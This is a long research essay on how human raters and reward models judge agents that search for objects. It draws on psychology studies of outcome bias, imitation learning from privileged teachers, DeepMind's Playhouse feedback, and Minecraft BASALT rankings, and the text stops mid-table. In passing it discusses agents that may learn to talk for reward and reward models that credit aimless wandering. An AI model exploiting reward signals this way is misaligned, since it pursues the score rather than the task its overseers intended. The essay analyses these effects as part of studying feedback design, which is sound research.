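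Some animations ended with the student coming round the building and pausing for one frame. If there was a truck in the far spot, people took the pause as weak evidence that it wasn't the one the student had hoped for, but if the spot was empty, the pause didn't help them tell which missing truck the student wanted. People can thus interpret even a brief pause if they know what the student has just seen.

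In a second experiment, 176 people saw a path drawn on a map without the food carts and had to work out where three carts were. They knew which carts the agent liked best and that its favourites might be closed. One path started in view of the north spot, went far enough to see the west spot, and then returned north. Most people correctly concluded that the second-best cart was in the north and that the favourite was in the west but closed. The observers saw less than the agent did, but they could infer what it had found from its turning back. Across all the paths, their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.91. Both the observers' and the model's ratings were less certain for a longer path with several reversals.

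*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to a player who looks for keys in closed boxes on a grid, a task closer to the key search. Some participants wrote sentences about what the player believed, and others rated how likely those sentences were to be true. Their ratings correlated highly with those of a model much like Baker and colleagues'. In one example, the player finds box 3 empty and then walks past box 2 to box 1, which suggests that the player now thinks box 1 is more likely than box 2 to hold the key. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) uses 18 scenarios from the same kind of puzzle. In many of them, the player has a false belief and changes plan after opening an empty box. Scenarios like these would suit a test of whether raters count opening an empty box as a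 mistake.

People can also recognise that someone is trying to learn something, at least from close up. In *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions* (Croom, Zhou and Firestone, 2023), volunteers shook a closed box to find out either how many objects were inside or what shape they were. Observers then watched silent videos of the shaking and judged which of the two each volunteer was trying to find out. They were right 76% of the time in the first experiment. When the boxes had the same contents in both rounds, so that the contents couldn't give the answer away, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A follow-up, *Learning or doing?* (Croom, Zhou and Firestone, 2024), found that 100 observers could distinguish people shaking a box to learn about it from people shaking it to make something happen, such as shuffling the contents.

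These results are encouraging for raters of searches, but 64% accuracy would be poor for training labels. The videos also showed human hands at close range, which a dot on a floor plan does not, and a game agent's camera turns may look quite different from a person's glances.

### Knowing where the object is, and knowing how it ended

*Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* (Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein, 2016) describes what psychologists call the *curse of knowledge*, the difficulty of ignoring your own knowledge when you reason about someone who knows less. In a 2007 experiment by Birch and Bloom that closely resembles the case of the marked key, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges all the containers. Participants then estimate how likely Vicki is to look first in each one.

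Vicki should look for the violin in the blue container. Participants who knew only that the violin had been moved gave a 23% chance that she would look in the red container, which now stood where the blue one had been. Participants who knew that the violin was in the red container put that chance at 34%. When the violin was in a container in a less plausible place, knowing its location had no clear effect on participants' estimates.

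In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated the experiment seven times with about 3,000 people in total and found a smaller effect. They report Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread within a group. The original result was equivalent to a d of 0.47, and the combined estimate from the seven experiments was 0.20. Only two of the seven showed a clear effect of knowing where the violin was, and a third was borderline. In the largest, with around 300 people in each group, those who knew gave the red container 22% and those who didn't gave it 17%.

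Even the clear results are hard to interpret. In one experiment, people also gave the red container higher ratings when they knew that the violin was in the purple one, and when the story never mentioned that anyone had moved it. Knowing that the violin was in the red container can't explain those higher ratings. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt conclude that the effect is probably real but too small to matter much in everyday life. So a rater who sees the key on a map can probably still predict where an agent without the map will look.

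Judging whether the agent chose well seems harder. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which students read descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with their outcomes. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but they still rated the same decision more highly when it turned out well, an effect known as *outcome bias*.

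The first of these studies had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated part of it with 692 and replicated the result. Participants read about a man with heart disease who has a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Each participant read about only one outcome and rated the decision to operate from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.78 if the operation succeeded and 0.68 if it failed. The effect was large, with a d of 0.77 when the patient had made the decision and 1.10 when the doctor had. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, a page in a catalogue of replications, lists this as the only recorded replication and classes it as successful.

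Telling raters to ignore the outcome may not stop it from affecting their ratings. Aiyer and colleagues found that even the 44 participants who said the outcome shouldn't count rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), though the size of this difference is uncertain with so few people. Most participants thought the outcome *should* count, so they may have been answering a different question from the one the researchers had in mind. The replication used only one medical scenario, and no group rated the decision without learning the outcome, so we can't tell whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

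### When a view from above is good enough

These experiments give some idea of how far real raters are from the one in the two-room example, who judged entirely by the map. Suppose a rater gives a weight w to the minutes the agent really needs, given where the key is, and the rest of the weight to the minutes it should have expected to need. The near-first agent's lead is then

6w + 1.2(1 − w) when the key is near, and −2w + 1.2(1 − w) when it is far

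If w is 0.5, the near-first agent wins 63% of comparisons, so the reward model still learns the right order but underestimates the gap between the agents. The order reverses only when w exceeds about 0.87. Ordinary hindsight probably wouldn't produce a w that high, but raters who answered a question like "Which agent is closer to finishing?" as worded would have a w of 1. When the decision is closer, a smaller w reverses the order. If the probability that the key is in the near room were 0.3 instead of 0.4, near-first would still be the better choice by 0.4 minutes, but a w of just over 0.5 would reverse the order. None of the studies measured w, and it can't be inferred from a Cohen's d.

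People watching from above seem to interpret a search well when they can see what the agent could see at each moment, can follow its path from the beginning, and are asked what the agent wanted or believed. Baker and colleagues' first experiment met all three conditions. Its agent could also see in every direction and never forgot anything, and the researchers left out five scenarios in which the behaviour made no sense for a rational agent. Many game agents have a narrow field of view, and some, like the Bleeding Edge agent, forget a room within seconds, so raters who reason about them in the same way can misjudge them.

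A map for judging searches should therefore show the agent's field of view, including its direction, and hide the key until the rater has judged the choice of room. The rater can then see the key and answer a separate question about whether the agent succeeded. It may also help to ask the rater, before any rating, what the agent knew. Aiyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which drawing attention to people's intentions reduced outcome bias.

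### Learning from a teacher that knows where the key is

Agents can pick up the same problem without any raters. In imitation learning, an agent, called the student, learns to copy the actions of a teacher. The teacher is often a program with access to the whole map, because such a program can easily compute the shortest path. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, show what happens when the student can't see what the teacher sees. Even with perfect training, the student learns an average:

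student's action probabilities, given what it sees = the average of the teacher's action probabilities over all the situations that look the same to the student

They call the resulting difference between student and teacher the *imitation gap*. In the two-room example, the teacher knows where the key is, so it goes straight there and can't demonstrate how to search. It needs 4.4 minutes on average, and goes to the near room in 40% of episodes and the far room in 60%. A student that copies it picks a room at random in these proportions. If the student remembers which room it tried first, it needs 0.4 × 5.6 + 0.6 × 6.8 = 6.32 minutes on average, compared with 5.6 for an agent that always starts with the near room.

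In the paper's corridor example, the goal is at one end and the student starts in the middle, able to see only a short distance. It should pick a direction, walk until it can see that end, and turn back if the goal isn't there. But the teacher always walks straight to the goal, so the student learns to step left or right with equal probability until it happens to see an end. In experiments with a two-dimensional version, students did nearly as well as possible when their teachers could see as far as they could, and much worse when the teachers could see even a little further.

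Weihs and colleagues also found signs of the gap in realistic simulated buildings. When the agent knew the coordinates of its destination, students that only imitated a teacher succeeded in 76.7% of episodes, close to the 79.0% for agents that learned by trial and error from a reward. When the agent had to find an object of a given type, imitation succeeded in only 13.6% of episodes, against 31.6% for trial and error. This fits the theory, because only the second task hides the target's location, but the two tasks also used different simulators, so they aren't strictly comparable.

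Their remedy is to have the student imitate the teacher only where it could in principle reproduce the teacher's choices. An extra part of the student's network predicts the teacher's action from what the student sees. Where the prediction fails, training relies on the reward instead. On the object search, this method reached 22.7% success after a tenth of the training, twice the rate of trial and error at that point, but its final rate of 29.9% was slightly lower than that of trial and error. Researchers could filter ratings similarly by ignoring preferences that a model with the agent's inputs can't predict. In the two-room example, that would remove most of the map's influence, and the agent would have to learn from the time taken.

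Other researchers change the teacher. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) lowers the teacher's reward when it acts in ways the student can't match from its own view. A grid world in *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) shows why this could matter for looking around. The teacher sees all eight neighbouring squares and can move to the goal without turning. The student sees only three squares in front of it, so it has to keep turning to avoid obstacles, but an efficient teacher gives it no examples of turning.

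A more direct solution is to withhold information from the teacher. In *Racing the Clock*, Meher, He and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find as many objects of a given type, such as chairs, as possible in a limited number of steps. One teacher had the location of every object. A second had information about the parts of the building it had seen and the kinds of rooms that usually contain such objects, but not about the contents of rooms it hadn't entered. The first teacher collected more objects itself, but its student found 65.5% of the reachable objects in 2,000 steps, compared with 72.7% for the second teacher's student. The second teacher's student did better on average at every step limit tested, though the test covered only ten buildings and one type of student. For a rater, the equivalent view would be a floor plan that shows each room's contents only after the agent has looked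 inside.

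## DeepMind's Playhouse: raters who see through the agent's eyes

Another way to stop raters from seeing more than the agent is to show them the agent's view. DeepMind did this in studies published between 2020 and 2022, in which agents followed typed instructions in a simulated house. The raters had no map, but they could skip ahead in the recording to find out where an object was. Their written guidelines listed wandering into the wrong room as a mistake.

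### Setters and solvers

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, introduced the Playroom, an L-shaped room whose toys and furniture change in every episode. Two characters share the room. The *setter* looks around and then types a request or question, and the *solver* tries to carry it out or answer it. The bend in the room blocks lines of sight, so the solver may have to search for things.

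*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) moved the game to the Playhouse, whose rooms include a living room, a pantry and a bathroom. In one example, the setter asks whether there is a blue duck in any room without furniture. A solver that hasn't seen the whole house has to explore before it can answer.

The agents first learned by imitating recordings of people. They received the text of the dialogue and a colour picture from the solver's position, 96 pixels wide and 72 high. The 2021 agent got a new picture 3.75 times a second. A rater who watches from the same position has the same line of sight, but if the rater's video is sharper and smoother, the rater may recognise a duck on a distant shelf that is only a few coloured pixels in the agent's picture.

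### Judging clips from the Playroom

In 2020, raters watched each recording from the player's point of view, with the dialogue, and moved through it by sliding the mouse left or right. They decided whether the player had succeeded and marked the moment of success. DeepMind had first asked them to draw a curve showing how well the player was doing over time, but this took too long and the curves varied between raters.

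Long recordings also slowed the raters down, so the team trimmed them. A solver's clip started when the setter gave the instruction and lasted at most 60 seconds, which was long enough for over 95% of human episodes. If the solver typed a message, the clip ended five seconds later, because only the first message counted.

These cuts affect how a search looks. A solver may have wandered round the room before the instruction came and already know that the duck isn't behind the bend, but the rater doesn't see the earlier wandering, so the solver seems to skip a place it should have checked. A slow but sensible search may run past the 60 seconds. If the solver's first message is a question about which duck the setter means, it has apparently used up its only chance to answer.

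Raters also judged setters, using clips that ended as soon as the setter gave the instruction. DeepMind wanted to know whether the instruction made sense given what the setter had seen so far. If a setter asked for a blue teddy bear without first looking for one, this counted as a failure even if the room contained one. Ending the clip there hid everything the setter saw later, which helped raters judge the instruction by what the setter knew at the time instead of by its outcome. The solvers' clips were not cut before each decision in this way.

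### Marking progress in the Playhouse

For the reward model in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raters clicked on moments of progress and setback throughout each five-minute episode. They again used the mouse to scrub through the solver's view, with the dialogue shown alongside.

DeepMind collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. An episode usually contained three or four instructions, so each instruction got about four marks. Each episode had 1.2 raters on average, so the marks on most episodes reflect one person's opinion of what counted as progress.

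The guidelines told raters to mark a positive event when the solver completed an instruction or did something that brought it closer to doing so. They were to mark a negative event when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. The main example was an instruction to put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom:

| Positive | Negative |
|---|---|
| Picking up the orange duck | Picking up another object |
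| Moving into the bedroom | Wandering into a different room |
| Putting the duck on the shelf | Putting the duck somewhere else |
| | Saying random, irrelevant words |
| | Knocking over other objects in the room |

In tasks that involved dialogue, raters also marked each of the solver's messages. In one example, the setter asks the solver to put "the ball" in the box, and the solver asks whether that means the white one or the red one. The guidelines list this question as positive because it is relevant.

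### Asking earns credit, looking may not

DeepMind didn't measure how the guidelines affected searching, so we can only infer their likely effect from the wording.

The duck example works well if the duck is already in the bedroom, but "in the bedroom" may describe only the shelf. If the duck is in the pantry, the solver has to fetch it from there, and going into the bedroom first doesn't help. A careful rater would probably notice this and ignore the example, but someone working through hundreds of episodes may simply apply it.

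The guidelines are even less helpful when the setter doesn't say where the duck is. "Wanders" suggests aimless movement, so a rater could reasonably leave a deliberate check of the pantry unmarked. But the same rater can scrub ahead, see that the duck was in the bedroom, and mark the pantry visit as a mistake, just as a rater could with a map that shows the key.

Asking and looking can both help an agent that lacks information. The guidelines clearly reward asking, but none of their examples rewards looking into a room or turning round. One likely reason is that raters can tell the purpose of a question from its words but have to infer why a camera turned. The guidelines could add an example in which the object's location is unknown and the solver checks a room it hasn't seen before. Raters could leave that visit unmarked and give a negative mark only if the solver overlooks the object in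 plain view or goes back without reason to a room it has already searched.

### Turning marks into reward

The team's method, the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model, trains a network to give each moment a *utility*, U, based on all the pictures and dialogue up to that point. Training takes two moments from the same episode, an earlier one with utility u₁ and a later one with utility u₂, and looks at the marks between them:

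- If all the marks are positive, the loss is −ln σ(u₂ − u₁).
- If all the marks are negative, the loss is −ln σ(u₁ − u₂).
- If there are no marks, the loss is C × (u₂ − u₁)².
- If there are both positive and negative marks, training ignores the pair.

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, and C is a constant that sets how much unmarked stretches matter. Training minimizes the loss, which measures how badly the utilities fit the marks. When a positive mark falls between two moments with equal utilities, the loss is 0.69. Raising the later utility by two units lowers the loss to 0.13, while lowering it by two units raises the loss to 2.13. In an unmarked stretch, any change in utility adds to the loss, so training tends to keep the utility flat.

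The team also made artificial mistakes by swapping in an instruction or a solver's message from another episode, so that the network would learn to check whether the behaviour matched the request.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

reward = U(next moment) − U(this moment)

The sum of these rewards over an episode is the final utility minus the starting utility. An agent therefore gains nothing by repeatedly picking up and dropping the duck, as long as each drop lowers the utility by as much as the pickup raised it.

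The researchers also tried a network that predicted the marks directly, and they used its predictions as reward. Agents trained this way did better than those trained by pure imitation but significantly worse than those trained with the inter-temporal model.

### One search, from the first look to the last reward

Suppose the setter asks for the orange duck without saying where it is. The agent turns around in the living room, checks the pantry, and then finds the duck in the bedroom. A rater who already knows the duck is in the bedroom marks the pantry visit as negative. For simplicity, assume each mark changes the fitted utility by one unit.

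| What the agent does | Rater's mark | Reward | Utility afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns round in the living room | None | 0 | 0 |
| Enters the pantry | Negative | −1 | −1 |
| Finds no duck and leaves | None | 0 | −1 |
| Enters the bedroom | Positive | +1 | 0 |
| Picks up the duck | Positive | +1 | 1 |
| Brings it to the setter | Positive | +1 | 2 |

The agent isn't directly penalized for turning round, which is better than comparing unfinished searches, where a few seconds' delay could lose the vote. But it also gets no credit for learning that the pantry is empty, and the utility doesn't recover when it leaves unless the rater marks leaving as progress.

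Training never directly compares the moment before the pantry visit with the end of the search, because the method ignores pairs of moments that have both positive and negative marks between them. It learns that entering the pantry was bad and that everything afterwards was good, but no single comparison shows that the search as a whole was worthwhile.

The sum of the rewards still does. This search earns 2, going straight to the bedroom would earn 3, and standing still would earn 0. If the agent valued all rewards equally, it would search.

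However, the training discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward's value by 0.96 for each step into the future. If each observation counts as a step, at 3.75 observations per second, a reward four seconds away keeps 54% of its value, and one 20 seconds away keeps less than 5%. The penalty for entering the wrong room comes early, while most of the credit for finding the duck comes much later.

Suppose the duck is equally likely to be in any of three rooms. The agent needs 4 seconds to reach the first room and 12 seconds to get from each room to the next. Once in the right room, it needs 4 seconds to pick up the duck and another 12 to deliver it.

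| Where the agent finds the duck | Total reward | Discounted reward | Discounted, if wrong rooms go unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First room | 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Second room | 2 | −0.40 | 0.14 |
| Third room | 1 | −0.61 | 0.02 |
| Average | 2 | −0.04 | 0.35 |

The negative marks bring the average discounted reward slightly below zero, so the agent would do a little better by standing still than by searching. Without them, searching is clearly worthwhile. The numbers depend on my assumed times and equal marks, but they show how a guideline that seems harmless over a whole episode can discourage searching when training discounts later rewards.

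This calculation leaves out that the real agent kept learning to imitate people throughout its reward training. People search when they need to, so imitating them would make the agent less likely to stop exploring altogether.

A clarifying question, by contrast, can earn a positive mark immediately. Asking a live setter can be the best way to find the duck. During most of the reward training, though, the game replayed the setter's words and movements from an old recording while the agent acted freely. A replayed setter can't answer a new question, so the agent could earn reward for asking but couldn't learn how useful the answer would be. The team acknowledged that replay didn't easily allow back-and-forth conversation. It also reported that only the part of the agent that decided when to speak needed an extra penalty for straying from its imitation-trained behaviour. This could be because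 the agent had learned to talk for reward, or because of other problems with language training.

The pantry example fits the researchers' warning about short-sighted agents that avoid necessary steps. They noted that their method weights every mark equally. They suggested collecting judgements over longer interactions, but said the agent would then get feedback less often.

### What the training achieved

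The agent trained on both imitation and reward succeeded in 89% of its live interactions with people. The paper gives this as 93% of the human success rate in one place and 92% in another, which implies that people in the same role succeeded about 96% of the time. The agent also did significantly better than one trained only by imitation and finished its tasks sooner.

The agent clearly learned something useful from the marks. It is harder to say whether it became better at searching, because a faster agent may look in more sensible places or may just handle objects less clumsily. It improved more at tasks that involved moving things than at answering questions.

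DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) reports that an agent trained by imitation succeeded at instructions to build towers 28% of the time. Reward training raised this to 57%, and a second round with new recordings and marks raised it to 72%, compared with 61% for people. Tower building suits this kind of feedback because a rater can usually see whether the latest block improved the tower.

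The team also tested the agents on 162 scenarios from earlier games in which setters had tried to challenge the agent. Raters judged ten attempts per agent at each scenario, and the agent with reward training again did significantly better than the one without it. By my rough count, two-thirds of the instructions name or describe a room, as in "Lift boat in pantry". The agent may still have to find that room and look around inside it, but it doesn't have to decide which room to search. A few instructions leave this open, such as one to find a white robot somewhere in the house. A single success rate for all 162 scenarios is a poor measure of how well an agent handles those few.

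### The Standardised Test Suite

These scenarios come from the Standardised Test Suite, an evaluation method that DeepMind introduced in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022). The original version had 16 categories with ten scenarios each. For every scenario, the game replays part of a recorded interaction and forces the agent to repeat the human solver's actions. At a chosen moment, often just after the instruction, the agent takes over and acts for a fixed time. Raters later watch a recording of the agent's attempt and place one marker, at the first success or the first failure.

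Every agent therefore faces the same situations, and its memory receives the same pictures up to the takeover. This makes the suite fairer than live games, in which one agent may get easier instructions. Raters can also skip through a recording faster than they could play the game, and the suite took less than a sixth of the human time of live evaluation.

Because the time limit is fixed, a searching agent that has checked two reasonable rooms and is on its way to a third when time runs out has failed, just like one that never moved. Raters are also supposed to mark the failure when an agent makes a mistake and then corrects it, and a strict rater might apply this rule to an agent that picks up the wrong duck before finding the right one.

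After the takeover, the setter stands still and says nothing, so the agent can ask which room to search but won't get an answer. The test therefore leaves out most of what makes a clarifying question useful, even though such questions count as good behaviour in the guidelines for progress marks.

### Judges inside the game

In the live games of 2021 and 2022, the setter was also the judge. The setter controlled one character in the house and saw the solver as another. The setter had usually explored before giving an instruction and might well know where the duck was. But when the solver walked into another room, the setter had to follow it to see what it was doing.

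A rater with the recording may not know at first where the duck is, but sees every room the solver looks into and can go back to check each wrong turn. The setter may know that the solver is heading the wrong way, or may see none of the search and judge only whether the duck arrives.

The setter can also change what happens by answering the solver's questions, or by giving up and moving on to another instruction if the solver seems lost. The team noticed that people tended to give easier instructions to weaker agents. A setter who has watched an agent get lost may stop asking it to find things, and the agent's success rate then won't reflect that weakness.

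In some games, DeepMind also used a kind of live judge, a second person who watched through the agent's eyes. This person took control when the agent was clearly failing, completed the task, and then handed control back. These takeovers gave the agent examples of how to correct mistakes. They may have been less useful for searching, because an impatient helper could take over before a sensible search had time to succeed.

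In the 2020 study, people also played live with agents, and raters scored those episodes afterwards from the solver's view. They judged the best agent successful in 59% of the live games and 57% of the games with a replayed setter, which suggests that replaying the setter did little harm in those tasks. Because the raters had the same view in both cases, the study doesn't allow a comparison between the two kinds of judge.

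### How far the judges agreed

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* compares live judges with raters who watched recordings. The team ranked a set of agents by their live success rates and by their scores on the test suite. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.81, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation with the live ranking was 0.64 for automatically scored tasks and 0.46 for a measure of how well agents predicted human actions. The suite was thus a good substitute for live games for judging which agent was better overall.

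The comparison doesn't show that the two kinds of judge would agree about a particular search, because a correlation between averages can be high even if the judges often disagree about single episodes. The judges also watched different games. Both were asked whether the agent succeeded, so two agents that find the duck equally often would get the same score even if one checked each room once and the other kept returning to the pantry.

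Agreement among raters with the same view has similar limits. In the Playroom study, individual verdicts on human play matched the majority verdict about 92% of the time for one role and 88% for the other, though the paper's text and table disagree on which role had which figure. These figures overstate agreement somewhat because each rater's vote counts toward the majority. Three people tossing coins would match their own majority 75% of the time. Agreement also rises if all the raters make the same mistake, such as treating every entry into a wrong room as wandering.

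The test-suite team also checked its raters against reference episodes with known answers. The raters reached nearly 90% *balanced accuracy*, the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures. This is better evidence that they could recognise success, but it doesn't test whether they could recognise a good search that failed.

In a review of 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures, 41 involved rater mistakes, overly strict standards or ambiguous cases. Some ambiguous cases concerned the number of objects in a room, because players can't see every object without exploring. A rater who sees only the solver's view has the same problem. If the solver counts three tissue rolls without looking behind the sofa, the recording may not show whether there is a fourth.

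An agent without vision failed almost completely at following instructions but did reasonably well at answering questions, probably because many questions have only a few plausible answers. It could guess correctly whether there was a drum in the playroom without seeing anything. The researchers left a score that penalises guessing for later work. The 2020 rule for setters, which counted a lucky guess about a teddy bear as a failure, would have been a good starting point.

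### Remembering which rooms are empty

Other researchers have since developed related ways of learning from progress within an episode. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the approach as a separate type of feedback. *Event2Reward* (2026) combines the order of events in successful demonstrations with judgements of progress around marked events, including events from failed attempts. Robots trained with it did better on 40 simulated tasks and six real ones.

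To judge a search, such a reward model also has to keep track of what the agent has already learned. The pantry looks the same on a first visit and a second, but only the first rules it out as a hiding place. The Playhouse reward model received the whole episode up to each moment and had a memory, so in principle it could have told the two visits apart. That would have required raters to mark the visits differently and the model's memory to have retained the first visit until the second.

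More recent models often fail at this kind of memory even when they receive the full history. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that estimate how far a robot has got with a task. It used 24 tasks in which the current picture wasn't enough to judge progress, for example because the robot had to return a block to a place it had left earlier. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models were off by 16 to 31 points on average, but by only 3 to 7 points when they were given a correct description of the current step. Other AI models could supply much of this information automatically, which reduced one model's error by 63%. These tasks involved handling objects in known steps. For a house search, the equivalent information would be a list of the rooms the agent has checked and what it saw there.

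In their benchmark of robot reward models, Liang and colleagues found another weakness. Scores given during an attempt tracked how much of the recording had played more closely than the state of the task. Such a model could reward an agent for wandering just because time was passing, which is the opposite of what the Playhouse guidelines, read strictly, call for. Researchers would miss both errors if they looked only at searches that went straight to the object, so the test recordings should include sensible searches that begin in the wrong room and aimless ones that happen to end in the right one.

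## Minecraft BASALT: comparing pairs of videos of a search or a building task

Raters in the 2021 and 2022 BASALT competitions compared recordings of two agents attempting the same task in Minecraft, a game in which players explore and build in a landscape made of blocks. Raters in the Playhouse, by contrast, marked moments within one recording. In one BASALT task, the agent had to find a cave, and the 2022 raters answered separate questions about whether it found one and how well it searched.

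BASALT stands for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) proposed it to encourage methods that learn from people when nobody can easily program a score. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) released 3,049 of the comparisons from the second competition, each with a written reason, and 361 hours of recordings of people doing the tasks.

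| Task | What the agent has to do | Time limit | Average human attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Find a natural cave and end the episode inside it, without digging down from the surface | 3 minutes | 60 seconds |
| MakeWaterfall | Make a waterfall and end the episode with a good view of it | 5 minutes | 84 seconds |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Build a pen next to a village house and get at least two animals of one kind into it | 5 minutes | 119 seconds |
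| BuildVillageHouse | Build a house in the style of the village, then show it from all sides | 12 minutes | 391 seconds |

### What the raters watched

The videos showed the world from the agent's first-person view. According to AIcrowd, which hosted the competition, raters in 2021 watched at normal resolution so that the videos were easy to see, while agents typically received a much lower-resolution version of the same picture. The 2022 rules limited agents to the picture on the screen, which was 640 by 360 pixels.

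In 2021, the first raters were website visitors and other competitors. A small group of paid contractors then made the comparisons that decided the prizes. In 2022, the organisers hired 65 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, after testing their knowledge of Minecraft. These raters saw two videos side by side, with the task description above the videos and example videos to consult.

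The BEDD paper doesn't describe the playback controls or speed, although a screenshot of the waterfall form shows a time readout. Raters spent an average of 300 seconds on a FindCave comparison and 375 seconds on a house comparison, including the time to answer the questions and write a reason of at least 100 characters. Two house videos that ran to the time limit would take 12 minutes to watch, even if played simultaneously. Unless most agents stopped early, many raters must have skipped ahead or sped up the videos. Raters who do this with a search video can easily miss the agent looking briefly into a hollow.

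### Questions about the search itself

For FindCave, raters first said whether each player had found and entered a cave. They then compared the two players on seven points, including how fast they moved and how human-like they seemed. The form used "players" for agents too, because some videos showed people. The right-hand column below is inferred from the viewpoint, since Milani and colleagues didn't test how accurately raters could answer each question.

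| Which player was better at... | What first-person footage offers the rater |
|---|---|
| finding a cave fastest | The moment of entry in each video, which is easy to compare |
| looking in areas it hadn't already explored | Landmarks, from which the rater has to piece together the route |
| going to areas where caves are more likely | The terrain in view, plus the rater's knowledge of Minecraft |
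| noticing possible caves in its field of vision | Much the same picture as the agent's, though perhaps sharper |
| realising that it had found a cave | Whether the episode ended inside one |

First-person footage best suits the question about noticing caves, because a cave that never entered the frame doesn't count against the player. The question about unexplored areas is harder, because raters have to remember where the player has been. They may also expect the agent to remember it. The organisers' 2021 baseline, which learned by imitating people, had no memory. The agent by team KAIROS, which won that year, tracked its estimated position using its movement commands and the game's walking speed. A rater who sees an agent return to the same hill can't tell from the video which of these two agents it is.

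GoUp, the 2022 winner, rarely found caves, but raters thought it was reasonably good at searching and at reaching places likely to have them. Asking separate questions revealed this difference, which a single verdict would have hidden. Milani and colleagues suspect that the cave detector was the weak point, which is plausible because GoUp relied on a detector trained on 10,000 labelled images of caves and holes. If they are right, teaching the agent to recognise caves better would have helped much more than teaching it to walk more efficiently.

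However, the raters' answers about the search weren't independent of the outcome, because they had seen both endings and the form asked about success first. Outcome bias may therefore have raised the ratings of searches that ended in a cave. GoUp's ratings show that raters didn't judge its search by its failure alone, but they might have rated the search even higher if they hadn't seen how it ended. Researchers could stop both videos shortly before either player finds a cave, ask about the search, and then play the rest.

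### The reasons raters gave

Milani and colleagues print one randomly chosen reason for each task. In the FindCave example, the rater praised one player who "explored a lot" and went to many new places, and said the other "went AFK" (away from the keyboard). The rater evidently took standing still to mean that nobody was playing. That may have been correct, but an agent that stops to process a view or wait for daylight would look the same. In the waterfall example, neither player completed the task, and the rater preferred the one that seemed to know how to move around.

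In both reasons, the raters give credit for visible movement. This fits the worry that raters undervalue waiting and looking, but two examples can't show how common the pattern is. The researchers found that 79% of the reasons for FindCave were positive, but they classified reasons by sentiment rather than content, so the figure doesn't show what the raters liked. All the reasons are public, so someone could count how many mention standing still, turning round or revisiting a place, and check the videos to see whether any complaints were fair.

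The BEDD paper also doesn't report how often two raters disagreed about the same pair. The share of draws can't substitute for that figure, because two raters who both choose "draw" agree. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which reviews the 2022 competition, reports that raters called 28% of FindCave comparisons a draw, compared with 31% for the waterfall and 44% each for the pen and the house. FindCave's figure is probably lower because raters can easily prefer one failed search to another when one player has travelled further, while two failed attempts to build a pen give them less to compare.

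The same review gives the 2021 draw rate as 80%. Better agents may explain some of the later fall, but the organisers had also replaced the contractors who judged the videos with Mechanical Turk workers, who had to justify every choice.

### How TrueSkill makes a ranking

BASALT turned the answers about which player was better overall into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft researchers developed for matching players in online games. It describes each agent's skill by a mean, μ, and an uncertainty, σ. If we leave out draws, the predicted probability that agent A beats agent B is

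P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and β is how much an agent's performance varies from one attempt to the next. The formula resembles Bradley-Terry's, but it also takes account of how little is known about each agent. When either agent is new, σ is large and the prediction stays closer to 50%.

After each comparison, TrueSkill raises the winner's mean and lowers the loser's, with larger changes when the result is surprising or the agent's skill is uncertain. By default, every agent starts with a mean (μ) of 25 and an uncertainty (σ) of 8.3. If one new agent beats another, their means become about 29.4 and 20.6, and both uncertainties fall to 7.2. If they draw, both means stay at 25 and the uncertainties fall to 6.5. The 2022 competition used the uncertainties to choose which agents to compare next, so that raters judged the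 most informative pairs.

TrueSkill treats a draw as evidence that two agents are about equally good. But the overall question offered only "left", "right" and "draw", so raters probably also chose "draw" when they couldn't tell what had happened, for example if a pen was out of view at the end of both videos. Christiano and colleagues' system discarded pairs that raters couldn't compare. In BASALT, a draw chosen for this reason still pulls the two ratings together and reduces the uncertainty in them.

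The organisers then put the four tasks on a common scale. As Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, each agent's TrueSkill mean x became

score = (x − average over agents) / max(standard deviation over agents, 1)

and the final result was based on the scores for all four tasks. The lower limit of 1 prevents tiny differences from deciding the competition when all the agents behave alike. Shah and colleagues still thought that a repeat of the 2021 evaluation might have put the top three teams in a different order.

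### People far ahead of programs

These are the normalised scores of the top three teams in 2022, two expert human players, the organisers' imitation baseline, and an agent that pressed keys at random:

| | FindCave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
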